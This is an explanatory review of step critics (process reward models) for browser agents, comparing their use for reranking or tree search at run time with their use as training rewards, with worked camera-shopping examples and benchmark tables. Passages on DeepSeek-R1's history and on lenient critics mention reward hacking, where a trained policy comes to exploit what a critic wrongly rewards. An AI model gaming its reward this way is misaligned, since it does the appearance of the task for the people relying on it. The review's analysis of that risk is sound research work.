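# Step critics for web agents: choosing actions at run time or rewarding them in training

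## Step critics and the two ways to use them

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks in a browser. A person types a request, and a language model clicks, types and scrolls until it signals that the task is finished. The agent can make many mistakes on a long task, and one bad click early on can spoil everything after it. One remedy is a second model, a step critic, which scores individual actions. Papers usually call it a process reward model, or PRM.

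A developer can use a step critic in two ways. At run time, the agent can propose several actions at each step and execute the one with the highest score. In training, the scores can serve as the agent's reward, and afterwards the agent runs without the critic. It isn't obvious which use is better, because every critic makes mistakes and their effects differ between the two. A mistake at run time leads to a wrong click, but training on the same mistake can change the agent's weights so that it repeats the error on every similar page.

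### One browser task

Suppose a user asks a web agent to find the cheapest Sony camera under $400 and put it in the basket. The agent starts on the front page of an online shop. It receives an observation of the page, which is a screenshot, a text outline of the buttons, links and fields (an accessibility tree), or both. It replies with one action. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical list of actions: click, hover, type, press a key, scroll, open an address, go back or forward, switch tabs, or stop with an answer.

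The policy is the model that proposes the action. It is a probability distribution π(a | x) over actions a, where x consists of the task, the history and the current page. Because it is a distribution, two samples from the same page can differ. On the front page, the first may be to type "Sony camera" into the search box and the second to open the electronics category. Both uses of a critic depend on this variety, since there is nothing to choose between if every sample is the same.

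An episode runs from the first page to the stop action or a step limit. An outcome reward is one score for the whole episode, based on whether the agent completed the task. On simulated websites, a short program can inspect the final state and return 1 or 0. On live sites, researchers usually have another model judge the outcome. *OpenWebRL* (2026), for example, gives GPT-4.1 the task, the final response, recent screenshots and the history, and assigns a positive reward only if the episode succeeded and the agent kept to the required output format. Model judges make mistakes. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports 82.0% precision for the best version of its judge on 1,302 episodes, so about 18% of the episodes it passed were failures.

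Even a perfect outcome reward doesn't show which step caused a failure. Say the agent searches, sets the price limit, sorts by price, and then puts a camera bag in the basket. The episode earns 0, so the three good steps get the same reward as the bad one. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as episodes get longer. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), puts episodes at 50 to 200 steps, with a reward only at the last. The training experiments on live websites are much shorter, with limits of 20 or 30 steps. A step critic is meant to identify which of the four steps was the bad one.

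### What a step critic reads and returns

A step critic receives roughly the same input as the policy, plus the candidate action and often the policy's stated reason for it. The critic's output takes one of four forms.

- **A yes/no label.** Does this action advance the task? Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Shepherd*, trained a critic for phone agents on 52,000 interactions that people had labelled in this way.
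- **A probability.** A yes/no critic is itself a language model, so it gives "yes" a numerical weight before it prints anything. Chen and colleagues use that number when they need to rank candidates, since two plain yeses would tie.
- **A preference.** The critic of Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WebArbiter*, reads two candidate actions, writes a justification and names the better one. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) also trains critics to compare actions. Picking one of five takes a knockout tournament of four comparisons.
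- **Progress on a checklist.** The critic of Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, first splits the task into subgoals, then marks each one Yes, In Progress or No.

For the camera, the checklist might have four subgoals: search for Sony cameras, limit the price, pick the cheapest, and add it to the basket. The agent has already searched and now proposes to type 400 into the maximum-price field. If the critic assigns all the probability to one mark for each subgoal, the first counts 1 for Yes, the second counts 0.5 for In Progress, and the other two count 0. The checklist score is the average, 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. When the probability is spread across marks, each subgoal counts the probability of Yes plus half the probability of In Progress.

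The form of a critic's output makes some uses easier than others. A preference between actions helps an agent choose among candidates, but it doesn't show whether either action is useful, so a trainer who wants a reward must first turn comparisons into numbers. A yes/no label can be used directly in training but leaves ties when the agent must pick one action.

There is also the question of what "advance the task" means. Suppose the shop requires an account before anything can go in the basket. Opening the sign-in page leads away from the cameras, and a critic that looks for visible movement towards the goal may mark it down. *AgentPRM* (2025) discusses a similar case, logging in before posting a comment, and separates two quantities. Promise, written Q(s, a), is the expected final reward after taking action a in state s. Progress is the difference that the action makes:

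A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected final reward from state s before anyone has fixed the action. If the agent completes the task 60% of the time from the product page, and 70% of the time once it has opened the sign-in page, the promise of that click is 0.7 and its progress is 0.1. A critic can be accurate about one and still be a poor guide to the other. On a nearly finished task almost any harmless action has high promise.

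Critics also differ in when they judge an action. Most of those above score it before the agent executes it, so they must guess what it will do. Others score it afterwards. The scoring model of Koh and colleagues looks at the page the agent has reached, and one part of the step reward in *TGPO* (2025) checks whether the interface changed as expected. Waiting gives the critic better evidence, but the agent has already clicked, which matters much more for a "Buy now" button than for a price filter. As a compromise, *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) has another model predict the next page and gives that prediction to the critic.

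### Choosing actions at run time

The simpler run-time method is reranking, also known as step-level best-of-n. On the page of search results for "Sony camera" it goes like this:

1. Sample n candidate actions from the policy. With n = 5 they might be: set the maximum price to $400, sort by price, open the first camera listed (which costs $899), scroll down, search again.
2. Score each one with the critic.
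3. Execute the candidate with the highest score, say the price limit.
4. Read the new page and start again, until the chosen action is to stop.

Reranking doesn't change the policy's weights, so switching the critic off returns the agent to what it was before. Reranking also can't produce an action that the policy didn't propose. If none of the five candidates is good, the critic can only pick the least bad one.

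Tree search lets the agent go back to earlier pages. In Koh and colleagues' version, the program keeps a list of pages to examine, ordered by score. It takes the top page, scores it, and saves it if it is the best so far. If the score passes a threshold or the search budget has run out, the agent goes to the best page found. Otherwise the policy proposes several actions, the agent executes each of them, and the resulting pages join the list with the score of the page they came from, because scoring each one immediately would require even more going back and forth. The search then moves to whichever page is now at the top, which may be on a different branch. For example, if the agent opens a $380 camera and finds it out of stock, it can return to the results and try the next one. In these experiments, the search went at most five actions deep, tried at most five branches per page and examined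 at most 20 pages.

That scoring model rates pages, so it isn't strictly a step critic. *WebOperator* (2025) uses a step critic inside a tree search to score each candidate action from 0 to 1 before execution.

Names in this literature can be misleading. Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report results for "reward-guided trajectory search", which is reranking rather than tree search. Their procedure samples five actions at each step, executes the highest-scoring one, and never returns to an earlier page to try another branch. Much of the evidence that critics help "search" is therefore about reranking.

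### Rewarding actions in training

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that actions with a high reward become more probable. When the reward is the critic's score, one common procedure is:

1. Let the policy attempt many tasks and record the pages it reaches.
2. On each recorded page, sample a group of candidate actions.
3. Score each one with the critic.
4. Turn the scores into advantages, which say how much better each action was than some baseline.
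5. Update the weights, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the rest.
6. Repeat with the updated policy.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train web agents this way in *PRO-CUA* and never execute the candidates from step 2. The procedure is nearly the same as reranking up to the scoring, but it uses the scores to reward actions in training rather than to choose them at run time.

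The two standard algorithms differ at step 4. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each sample with the others in its group. In the simplest version, an action's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If the critic gives the five camera actions 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.4, so the first two get +0.6 and the others −0.4. If all five get 1, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that page. Many systems apply GRPO to whole episodes with an outcome reward, but the procedure above applies it to single steps.

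PPO (proximal policy optimization) needs no group. It trains a value model V alongside the policy, to forecast how much reward is still to come from a given page, and asks whether things went better than forecast. For one step the surprise is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount on later rewards. The advantage is a weighted sum of the surprises from step t to the end of the episode. Reinforcement learning papers often call this value model a "critic", and *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) does so when it contrasts PPO with GRPO. It is a different thing from a step critic: it forecasts reward, while the step critic supplies it.

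The training algorithm affects how a critic's scores credit an action. When Chen and colleagues train a phone agent with PPO, the critic scores every step of a complete episode, and an action can earn credit for later steps. Opening the sign-in page, for example, earns more credit if the steps after it score well. In the step-level GRPO of He and colleagues, an action earns credit only from its own score, so the agent will learn to avoid signing in if the critic undervalues it. A trainer can also combine step scores with outcome signals. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* adds a step score to the advantage during training, and that advantage can come from outcomes.

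Both algorithms limit how far one update can move the policy, by clipping the gain from any large change in an action's probability. Over many updates the policy can still travel a long way. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence from the starting policy, or from some other reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | x) ln [ π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ]

The divergence is in nats when computed with the natural logarithm, and it is 0 when the two policies agree. Suppose the starting policy set the price limit 20% of the time and did something else the other 80%, and training reverses those figures. The divergence on that page is then 0.8 × ln 4 − 0.2 × ln 4, or about 0.83 nats. Trainers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the objective to keep the policy near its reference. The same measure applies to reranking, which also shifts the agent's behaviour away from what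 the policy alone would do.

### Test beds

Six test beds supply most of the figures.

- **WebArena-Lite** has 165 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a content management system and a map. It is a subset of the 812 tasks in WebArena, with corrected programs to check success.
- **WebVoyager** sets tasks on live websites, and a model judges the result.
- **Mind2Web-Live** does the same with other sites. The eight success rates that He and colleagues print for their own runs and baselines on it all fit whole numbers of tasks out of 72, which suggests a set of about that size, where one task is worth 1.4 percentage points.
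- **Online-Mind2Web** is a third live set, and comes from the same paper as the automatic judge with 82.0% precision.
- **AndroidWorld** has 116 multi-step phone tasks in an emulator, with programs to check success.
- **AndroidControl** tests single-step prediction on recorded phone episodes. The model names the next action, and the score is how often its type, or the whole action, matches the recording.

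Live sites change, and some block automated visitors. He and colleagues drop those sites, along with all Google, GitHub and Allrecipes tasks in WebVoyager, so their scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the full sets.

Phone results matter for web agents because most web papers test only one use of a critic. Kim and colleagues use their critic to choose actions and leave training to future work, as do Zhang and colleagues. He and colleagues use theirs only for training. Chen and colleagues test both uses on phones, with the same critic and the same starting agent.

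How far that comparison applies to browsers is uncertain. He et al. warn that their web results may not carry over to phone and desktop software, which may differ in interaction patterns, interface conventions and safety constraints. For the same reasons, phone results may not carry over to the web. The phone critic's tests were also easier in one respect. Half of its training data came from AndroidWorld and half from the training portion of AndroidControl, so both tests resembled what it had seen, whereas the web critics were trained on one collection of sites and tested on WebArena-Lite's copies of others. The AndroidControl test doesn't run episodes, so a wrong action never leads to a worse screen.

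Most of the agents also use modest models, either open ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters or GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from 2024. Their success rates are limited evidence of what current agents can do, and a critic that helps a weak policy may help a strong one less.

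## The case for using the critic to choose actions at run time

The main practical appeal of using a critic at run time is that it doesn't require changing the policy's weights. A developer who uses a model such as GPT-4o through an API can't access its weights, but can still ask it for five actions instead of one and let a critic pick. The same critic can be used with another policy when a better one comes out. Kim and colleagues describe reranking as a way to adapt a model without fine-tuning it. Koh and colleagues applied one search procedure to both GPT-4o and the open model Llama-3-70B without training either.

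Kim and colleagues also argue that web agents have little alternative to using the critic at run time, because some actions on websites can't be undone. In mathematics, a model can write eight solutions and a judge can choose the best one afterwards. But an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable flight may buy eight tickets. The agent therefore has to choose before each click, since a judgment of the whole episode would come too late.

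The critic's task is also fairly easy, because it only has to rank a few candidate actions. If it scores every action on a shop's pages 0.2 too high, it still ranks the same candidate first. Step-level GRPO shares this advantage, because subtracting the group's average removes the same error. When the critic does choose a bad action, the mistake affects only that episode.

### When reranking helps

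Let p be the probability that a single sample from the policy is a good action, and q the probability that the critic's pick is good. Reranking helps if q is larger than p. If a task needs T good actions in a row and the agent can't repair a mistake, reranking changes the success rate from pᵀ to qᵀ. For an eight-step task, an increase from 0.85 to 0.90 per step raises the success rate from 27% to 43%. If the critic's picks are slightly worse than the policy's samples, the success rate falls just as sharply.

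The candidates set a ceiling on q. With n independent samples, the probability that at least one is good is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On a hard page where each sampled action has a 30% chance of being good, five independent samples would include a good one 83% of the time, so a perfect critic would raise the chance of choosing a good action from 30% to 83%. Real samples from one model resemble each other, so the actual gain would be smaller.

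A better policy also makes it harder for the critic to help. If the policy's first sample is already good 95% of the time, a critic that picks a good action 90% of the time makes the agent worse.

### How Web-Shepherd scores an action

Kim and colleagues trained their critic, Web-Shepherd, on data built from human demonstrations. Annotators wrote 851 tasks for 50 websites and recorded how to complete them, which gave 9,473 correct actions. Several language models supplied up to five rejected alternatives for each correct action, 30,960 in all. The paper's figure of 40,000 preference pairs appears to be the sum of these two counts, but pairing each rejected action with its correct one gives about 31,000 pairs.

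An alternative that differs from the human action isn't always wrong. For example, one agent may click on the search box before typing while another types straight away. Kim and colleagues used rules to filter out such cases, but acknowledge that the rules miss some. Training the critic on more rejected actions raised the GPT-4o-mini agent's score on WebArena-Lite from 24.85%, with one rejected action for every correct one, to 32.12%, with four.

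The critic usually writes checklists of three to five subgoals. It learned to do this from examples that GPT-4o generated from the task and, for annotated tasks, the human recording. The subgoals are deliberately coarse, so that "set the filters" counts as one item whichever filter the agent sets first. At every step, the critic writes a paragraph of feedback on the proposed action before it marks the subgoals.

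Training uses ordinary next-word prediction on the feedback and the marks. The base models have only 3 or 8 billion parameters, and training took about 16 GPU-hours.

Written out for L subgoals, the checklist score of action a on page o is

r(o, a) = (1/L) Σₗ [ Pₗ(Yes) + 0.5 · Pₗ(In Progress) ]

The critic produces five judgments of each action and averages their scores. Suppose the camera agent has just searched for Sony cameras, and the critic must choose between typing 400 into the maximum-price field and opening the first camera in the list, which costs $899. One judgment of each might give these values:

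| Subgoal | Type 400 as the maximum price | Open the $899 camera |
|---|---|---|
| Search for Sony cameras | 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.97 | 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.97 |
| Limit the price | 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Pick the cheapest | 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Add it to the basket | 0.00 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.09 |
| **Score (average)** | **0.42** | **0.34** |

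The price limit wins by 0.08. The finished search adds the same amount to both columns, so it has no effect on the choice.

The probabilities contain information that the printed marks leave out. Kim and colleagues tested this on 776 recorded steps, each with one correct action and four rejected ones. With a single set of printed marks, the 8-billion-parameter critic ranked the correct action first 67.4% of the time. Using the probabilities behind those marks raised this to 79.2%, and averaging the probabilities over five judgments raised it to 86.1%.

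### What reranking gained on WebArena-Lite

Kim and colleagues then tested agents on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. At each step they sampled 20 actions from the policy, kept the five most frequent, and executed the one with the highest score. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Critic | GPT-4o-mini as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% (39) | 31.52% (52) |
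| Prompted GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% (26) | not reported |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.24% (40) | 26.67% (44) |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.12% (53) | 36.97% (61) |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.55% (57) | 39.39% (65) |

With the larger critic, GPT-4o-mini outperformed GPT-4o without a critic. The gains were 18 tasks for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for GPT-4o. For two independent runs of 165 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the first gain is a little over two standard errors and the second about one and a half. The runs share their tasks, which probably makes the true uncertainty somewhat smaller. Both sizes of critic improved both policies, which also supports the result.

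The benefit varied by site. Of the 18 additional tasks GPT-4o-mini completed, 13 were on the content management system and the map. When GPT-4o used the larger critic, its successes on the code-hosting site fell from 18 of 32 tasks to 15.

The results for prompted GPT-4o-mini show that reranking with a poor critic can be much worse than no reranking. This is probably partly due to how the candidates are selected. If 15 of the 20 samples agree on one action, the other four candidates are actions the policy rarely takes, yet the critic considers all five on equal terms, and frequency only breaks ties. A poor critic will therefore promote actions that the policy would almost never have taken by itself.

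On the 69 recorded steps from WebArena, GPT-4o-mini without a checklist gave its top score to the correct action four times. Random choice would have been right about 14 times. With a reference checklist, GPT-4o-mini was right 27 times and the larger Web-Shepherd model 66 times. The critics ranked in the same order in the live test. The checklist made GPT-4o-mini much more accurate, but it still couldn't help GPT-4o as a critic.

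A critic's written feedback can also help. In another experiment, the agent used this feedback to revise its action, up to twice, whenever the score fell below that of the previous step. GPT-4o-mini completed 46 tasks this way, compared with 39 on its own and 57 when the critic chose the action by reranking.

None of this shows that search beats training, because Kim and colleagues only compared using the critic in search with not using it at all. They ran no reinforcement learning, which they say needs significant computing resources. They do offer indirect evidence on how the critic might behave as a reward. For each episode, they subtracted the average score of the earlier steps from the score of the last step. A larger difference went with a higher success rate for the smaller Web-Shepherd, but showed no clear relation to success for GPT-4o-mini. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign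 that Web-Shepherd is less prone to overoptimization. But those episodes came from reranking, where the policy could not learn what the critic wrongly rewards.

### A critic that reasons before it chooses

WebArbiter, the critic of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the checklist with reasoning from principles. It writes principles suited to the task and the page, compares two actions against them, and then names the better one. For a task that involves a filter, one principle might be that the agent should check the filter's setting before reading off an answer. Principles written for the current page are meant to hold up better than a fixed list of subgoals when the layout changes.

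Zhang and colleagues trained the critic on the data behind Web-Shepherd. They had OpenAI's o3 write example justifications for 10,000 pairs and trained the critic to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, rewarding the critic with +1 for naming the action a human had chosen and −1 otherwise. These rewards train the critic itself, which is different from using a critic to reward an agent.

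Both stages mattered. A version trained without the imitation stage and the principles picked the correct action out of five on 86.0% of test steps from Mind2Web, the collection of sites behind the training data. On WebArena's sites it scored 35.8%, below the 42.8% the model scored before any training. The full critic scored 89.5% on Mind2Web and 68.7% on WebArena. Training can therefore make a critic accurate on familiar sites but worse than before on some unfamiliar ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use one critic with any agent on any site.

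In live reranking of five candidates, Zhang and colleagues report average success of 40.52% with GPT-4o-mini and 47.01% with GPT-4o, against 34.34% and 40.65% for Web-Shepherd. (A revision from April 2026 gives the lead as up to 6.4 points. The abstract that Zhang and colleagues published with the ICLR 2026 conference says 7.2.)

This comparison is inexact. The rows for Web-Shepherd and for no critic come from the earlier paper, which used 165 tasks, while the new percentages are consistent with a set of 155. The averages also give each site equal weight, regardless of how many tasks it has. Counted by task, agents using GPT-4o-mini succeeded 63 times with WebArbiter and 57 times with Web-Shepherd. Agents using GPT-4o succeeded 72 and 65 times. If the 155 tasks are a subset of the 165, and Web-Shepherd's agents failed all ten of the others, WebArbiter's lead is six tasks with GPT-4o-mini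 and seven with GPT-4o.

Some of that lead may also come from the setup. Both papers tested GPT-4o as the policy with prompted GPT-4o-mini as the critic. Kim and colleagues got 44 successes from 165 tasks, or 27%, and Zhang and colleagues got 50 from 155, or 32%. Differences in the critic's prompt or in the agent could explain this gap. WebArbiter is probably the better critic, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, as is the 15 to 17 point gain it appears to give an agent without a critic.

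Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,150 recorded steps. On its WebArena steps, GPT-4o-mini ranks the correct action above all four alternatives 56.7% of the time, and the larger Web-Shepherd only 43.9%. The order reversed when the two critics reranked a GPT-4o-mini agent's actions live on WebArena's sites, where Web-Shepherd added 18 successes and GPT-4o-mini added one. Web-Shepherd was also far ahead on the earlier benchmark. Accuracy on recorded steps evidently depends a good deal on who assembled the candidate actions, and it is a weak substitute for running the agent.

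### Predicting the next page

A critic can also use a world model, a second model that predicts the page each candidate action would lead to. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* introduces a new way to train the world model.

An obvious method is to train it to reproduce the next page in full. Most of a page stays the same after a click, however, so the one change that matters can get lost in a long copy. The new method instead rewards descriptions that tell outcomes apart:

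1. Take a page from which earlier agents tried at least two different actions, with a record of where each one led.
2. Have the world model describe the result of one action.
3. Show a judge model the description and two real pages, one from that action and one from another. The judge doesn't see the task or the action.
4. Reward the world model if the judge picks the right page.

With an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way, the judge picked correctly 80.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 47.8%, no better than the 50% expected from random guessing, when the same base model was instead trained on the same data to copy the next page's accessibility tree.

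The descriptions also improved ranking. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter critic picked the correct action out of five on 55.8% of the steps when it saw only the actions, and on 72.7% when it also saw each action's predicted outcome. The critic came close to WebArbiter's 74.6% without any training in written reasoning, so knowing what an action will do seems to help about as much as reasoning carefully about it.

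In the live test on WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o both proposed and ranked the actions. It completed 23 of 165 tasks (13.94%) with one action per step, 36 (21.82%) when it chose among five of its own proposals, and 47 (28.48%) when it also had the world model's predicted results. The world model's training data came from WebArena's own sites, including the shop and forum used in the test, so its predictions might be worse on an unfamiliar site.

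### Searching with a way back

In 2024, Koh and colleagues gave an early demonstration that tree search, which lets an agent go back to earlier pages, works on realistic websites. It raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a related set of 910 tasks that require looking at images. The agent could take at most five actions, both with and without search.

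Their scores came from GPT-4o, prompted to say whether the agent had succeeded (1), had failed but was on the right track (0.5), or had simply failed (0). The search used the average of 20 such judgments. To see how much the scores mattered, Koh and colleagues swapped the scoring model and left the rest alone, on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks:

| Source of the scores | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
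| GPT-4o, one judgment per page | 28.5% |
| LLaVA (an open model), 20 judgments | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 judgments | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgments | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

Asking the same model 20 times instead of once added 8.5 points, so much of the error in a single judgment must have been random. The last row gives a rough limit on what a better critic could achieve. Even when the search could recognize success perfectly, the agent failed more than half of the tasks, because the policy never proposed the right actions or the search ended too soon. A perfect step critic might do somewhat better, since the success check gives no credit for partial progress.

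Trying five actions at the current page and looking no further gave 32.0%, while looking five actions ahead gave 37.0%, so 7.5 of the 12.5 points gained came from choosing among immediate actions. This is close to reranking, except that the agent executed each candidate before scoring the result. Sampling whole episodes and keeping the best one worked less well, levelling off at about 30% after seven episodes.

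Search helped most on medium-length tasks. It raised success from 12.7% to 22.2% on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, and from 10.2% to 14.9% on tasks that take ten or more. A search that goes five actions deep can't reach the end of these longer tasks.

*WebOperator* reports a much higher figure, 54.6% on all 812 WebArena tasks, also with GPT-4o. Its critic follows Web-Shepherd's checklist method but uses GPT-4o with a prompt instead of a trained model. It would be easy to credit the critic and the tree for the improvement over 19.2%. The experiments on 155 tasks of WebArena-Lite, which add one component at a time, suggest otherwise:

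| Agent, with each component added to those above | Success rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step | 47.74% | 74 |
| Offer only actions that the page allows | 49.03% | 76 |
| Check each action for errors before execution | 53.55% | 83 |
| Propose several actions | 52.90% | 82 |
| Merge duplicate actions | 54.19% | 84 |
| Vary the prompt to get more diverse actions | 54.84% | 85 |
| Tree search | 51.61% | 80 |
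| Special handling of irreversible actions, and shortcuts for going back | 51.61% | 80 |
| Rules for choosing the next action | 58.71% | 91 |
| Test each return to an old page in a separate tab | 60.00% | 93 |

The agent completed 74 tasks without any search. Filtering out impossible and broken actions added nine more. Proposing several actions lost one, and plain tree search lost five. The largest gain came from rules that make the search favor actions it can undo, postpone those it can't, and delay accepting a proposal to stop. These rules supplement the critic's scores and sometimes override them.

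Most of the individual differences are too small to trust, since chance alone could move either figure by several tasks. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that a critic plus tree search is enough. In the full WebArena test, the search did return to an earlier page at least once in about 40% of the successful episodes. Going back may not have been necessary in all of them, because an agent can often recover by moving forward.

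The success rate also rose with the search budget, from 24.4% with 5 steps to 54.6% with 20. Part of that rise isn't due to search, because many tasks can't be finished in five steps. The agent could also consult examples from earlier episodes on WebArena's sites, which would have helped with or without a critic.

### Whether the gain survives a stronger policy

GPT-4o is the strongest policy in all of these experiments. If p rises and the critic stays the same, the gain from reranking should shrink, but the evidence for this is mixed.

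Weaker policies gained more than stronger ones in some tests but not others. With Kim and colleagues' larger critic, GPT-4o-mini completed 18 more tasks and GPT-4o completed 13 more. With Koh and colleagues' tree search, the weaker Llama-3-70B gained more than GPT-4o on VisualWebArena (9.1 points against 7.5) but less on WebArena (2.5 against 4.2). A weak policy has more mistakes to correct, but it also proposes fewer good actions to choose from.

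The same model's baseline score can also vary widely between papers. GPT-4o with one action per step completed 14% of WebArena-Lite in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, 32% in Kim and colleagues' test and 48% in *WebOperator*, on 165, 165 and 155 tasks respectively. The prompts, the page format and possibly the model version differed. This 34-point spread is larger than the gain from any critic, so comparing final scores across papers is a poor way to judge which critic is best.

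When choosing among five actions, the 14% agent and the 32% agent each completed 13 more tasks. *WebOperator*'s agent, which better filtering had already brought to 54%, completed one fewer task when it proposed several actions. The gain seems to disappear for the best agent, but the critics were different in each case and only Web-Shepherd was specially trained, so a trained critic might have helped that agent too. A developer with a current model would have to measure the gain again, and would want to improve the basic agent first, since that appears to be cheaper than search.

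### The claim about training

Much of the case so far concerns only search. Showing that a critic is more useful in search than in training also requires evidence about training, and none of the experiments above used a critic's scores to train an agent.

Outside browsing, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason. The model's developers tried process reward models early on but gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons. It was hard to define a single step of general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Using a model to score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and keeping that model up to date required a further training pipeline.

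DeepSeek had the resources to try step critics in training, but its objections to them apply only partly to web agents. Steps are easy to define in a browser, since each click or typed phrase is one action. Judging a step is still difficult, as the trouble with GPT-4o-mini as a critic shows. Whether reward hacking is inevitable for web agents has to be tested, and a team that trains a small policy on short browser tasks may optimize against its critic far less than DeepSeek did.

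## The case for using the critic as a training reward

When an agent reranks, every mistake by the critic can become an action. If the critic wrongly ranks the $899 camera first on one page, the agent opens it. In training, one wrong mark changes the policy's weights only slightly, and thousands of marks from other pages change them too. He and colleagues therefore argue that a noisy critic does less harm in training than in reranking. As long as the critic passes good actions more often than bad ones, its random mistakes should largely average out.

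Tolerance of the critic's errors would be valuable because current models aren't very good at judging single steps. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly judged 75% or 78% of hand-labelled steps from desktop tasks, depending on the prompt. An agent that reranks also continues to need the critic at every step of every task, according to He and colleagues.

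### How PRO-CUA trains an agent

PRO-CUA (He and colleagues) alternates between browsing and step-level GRPO for ten rounds. In each round, the current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, with up to 20 steps per task. The agent then proposes new actions for the pages it reached, and the critic scores each action 1 or 0.

The pages come from the agent's own runs because expert recordings contain only the pages that experts reach. An agent that mistypes a price and lands on an empty results page needs practice at recovering, and few demonstrations would include that page. He and colleagues keep only the runs in which the agent finished with an answer, right or wrong. This removes many near-identical pages from runs where the agent got stuck, but also some of the situations where it most needs help.

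Since the proposed actions aren't executed, the critic is prompted to predict what each one would do. It receives the task, the earlier actions, the proposal and the current screenshot, with a red mark where the click would land. It must fail an action that hits the wrong element, relies on something that isn't on the page, repeats an earlier step or makes no progress on the task. It must also fail an action if a strictly better one exists. Scrolling through the cameras therefore fails when a price filter is visible, even though scrolling might eventually find the right camera.

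He and colleagues compare this with two simpler ways to learn from the agent's own runs. One is to imitate the successful runs. The other also uses GRPO on groups of proposed actions, but replaces the critic with a rule that compares each proposal with the action the agent took on the same page in a successful run. To match, the proposal must be the same type of action, click inside the same element and contain similar text. A match accounts for 90% of the reward, and valid formatting accounts for the other 10%.

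That rule can give good actions too little reward and can also reward bad ones. If the agent sorted by price in its successful run, a proposal to set the maximum price earns only the formatting credit, although it is just as good. If the successful run included a pointless detour, the rule rewards repeating it. The rule also can't be applied to pages from failed runs, since they provide no trusted action to match.

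### One group by hand

Suppose the agent has searched for Sony cameras and the policy proposes four actions on the results page. An accurate critic passes the first two with a mark of 1 and fails the others with a mark of 0. The average mark is 0.5, so each good action gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and each bad one gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The table adds two critics that are more lenient.

| Proposed action | Accurate critic: mark, advantage | Lenient critic: mark, advantage | Critic that passes everything: mark, advantage |
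|---|---|---|---|
| Set the maximum price to $400 | 1, +0.5 | 1, +0.25 | 1, 0 |
| Sort by price, lowest first | 1, +0.5 | 1, +0.25 | 1, 0 |
| Open the $899 camera | 0, −0.5 | 1, +0.25 | 1, 0 |
| Search for "Sony camera" again | 0, −0.5 | 0, −0.75 | 1, 0 |

GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's marks. For the accurate critic, this turns ±0.5 into ±1 without changing which actions become more likely.

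If the critic gave scores on a continuous scale, uniform leniency would do no harm, because GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group's average. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its scores for whole episodes.

When the critic gives marks of 1 and 0, leniency does some damage because it turns certain 0s into 1s. In the middle column, training slightly encourages the agent to open the $899 camera. The two good actions still gain, but only half as much as before. In the last column, the agent learns nothing from the page, which wastes effort but doesn't make the agent worse.

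Averaging helps with the middle case. Suppose the critic always passes the good actions and passes each bad action half the time, at random. Over many such pages, a good action gets an average advantage of +0.25 and a bad one −0.25. The training signal is half as strong as with an accurate critic, but it still favors the good actions. If the agent used the same marks for reranking and broke ties at random, it would execute a bad action 29% of the time. That is better than the 50% from picking any of the four at random, but the rate would never improve, whereas training could keep making the bad actions rarer. This is the best case for He and colleagues' argument, and it depends on the mistakes being random, because a critic that passes the $899 camera every time gives it the same credit as the price filter.

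GRPO also learns most from pages where few actions pass. If only one of four passes, it gets +0.75. He et al. see this as a benefit because it concentrates training on what the agent finds hard. But if all four actions are bad and the critic wrongly passes one, that action also gets +0.75, more than any good action gets in the table. Critics are probably also least reliable on hard pages.

### Results on live websites

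He and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and its 8-billion-parameter sibling. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no further training | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 4B, imitating successful runs | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| 4B, rule-based step rewards | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
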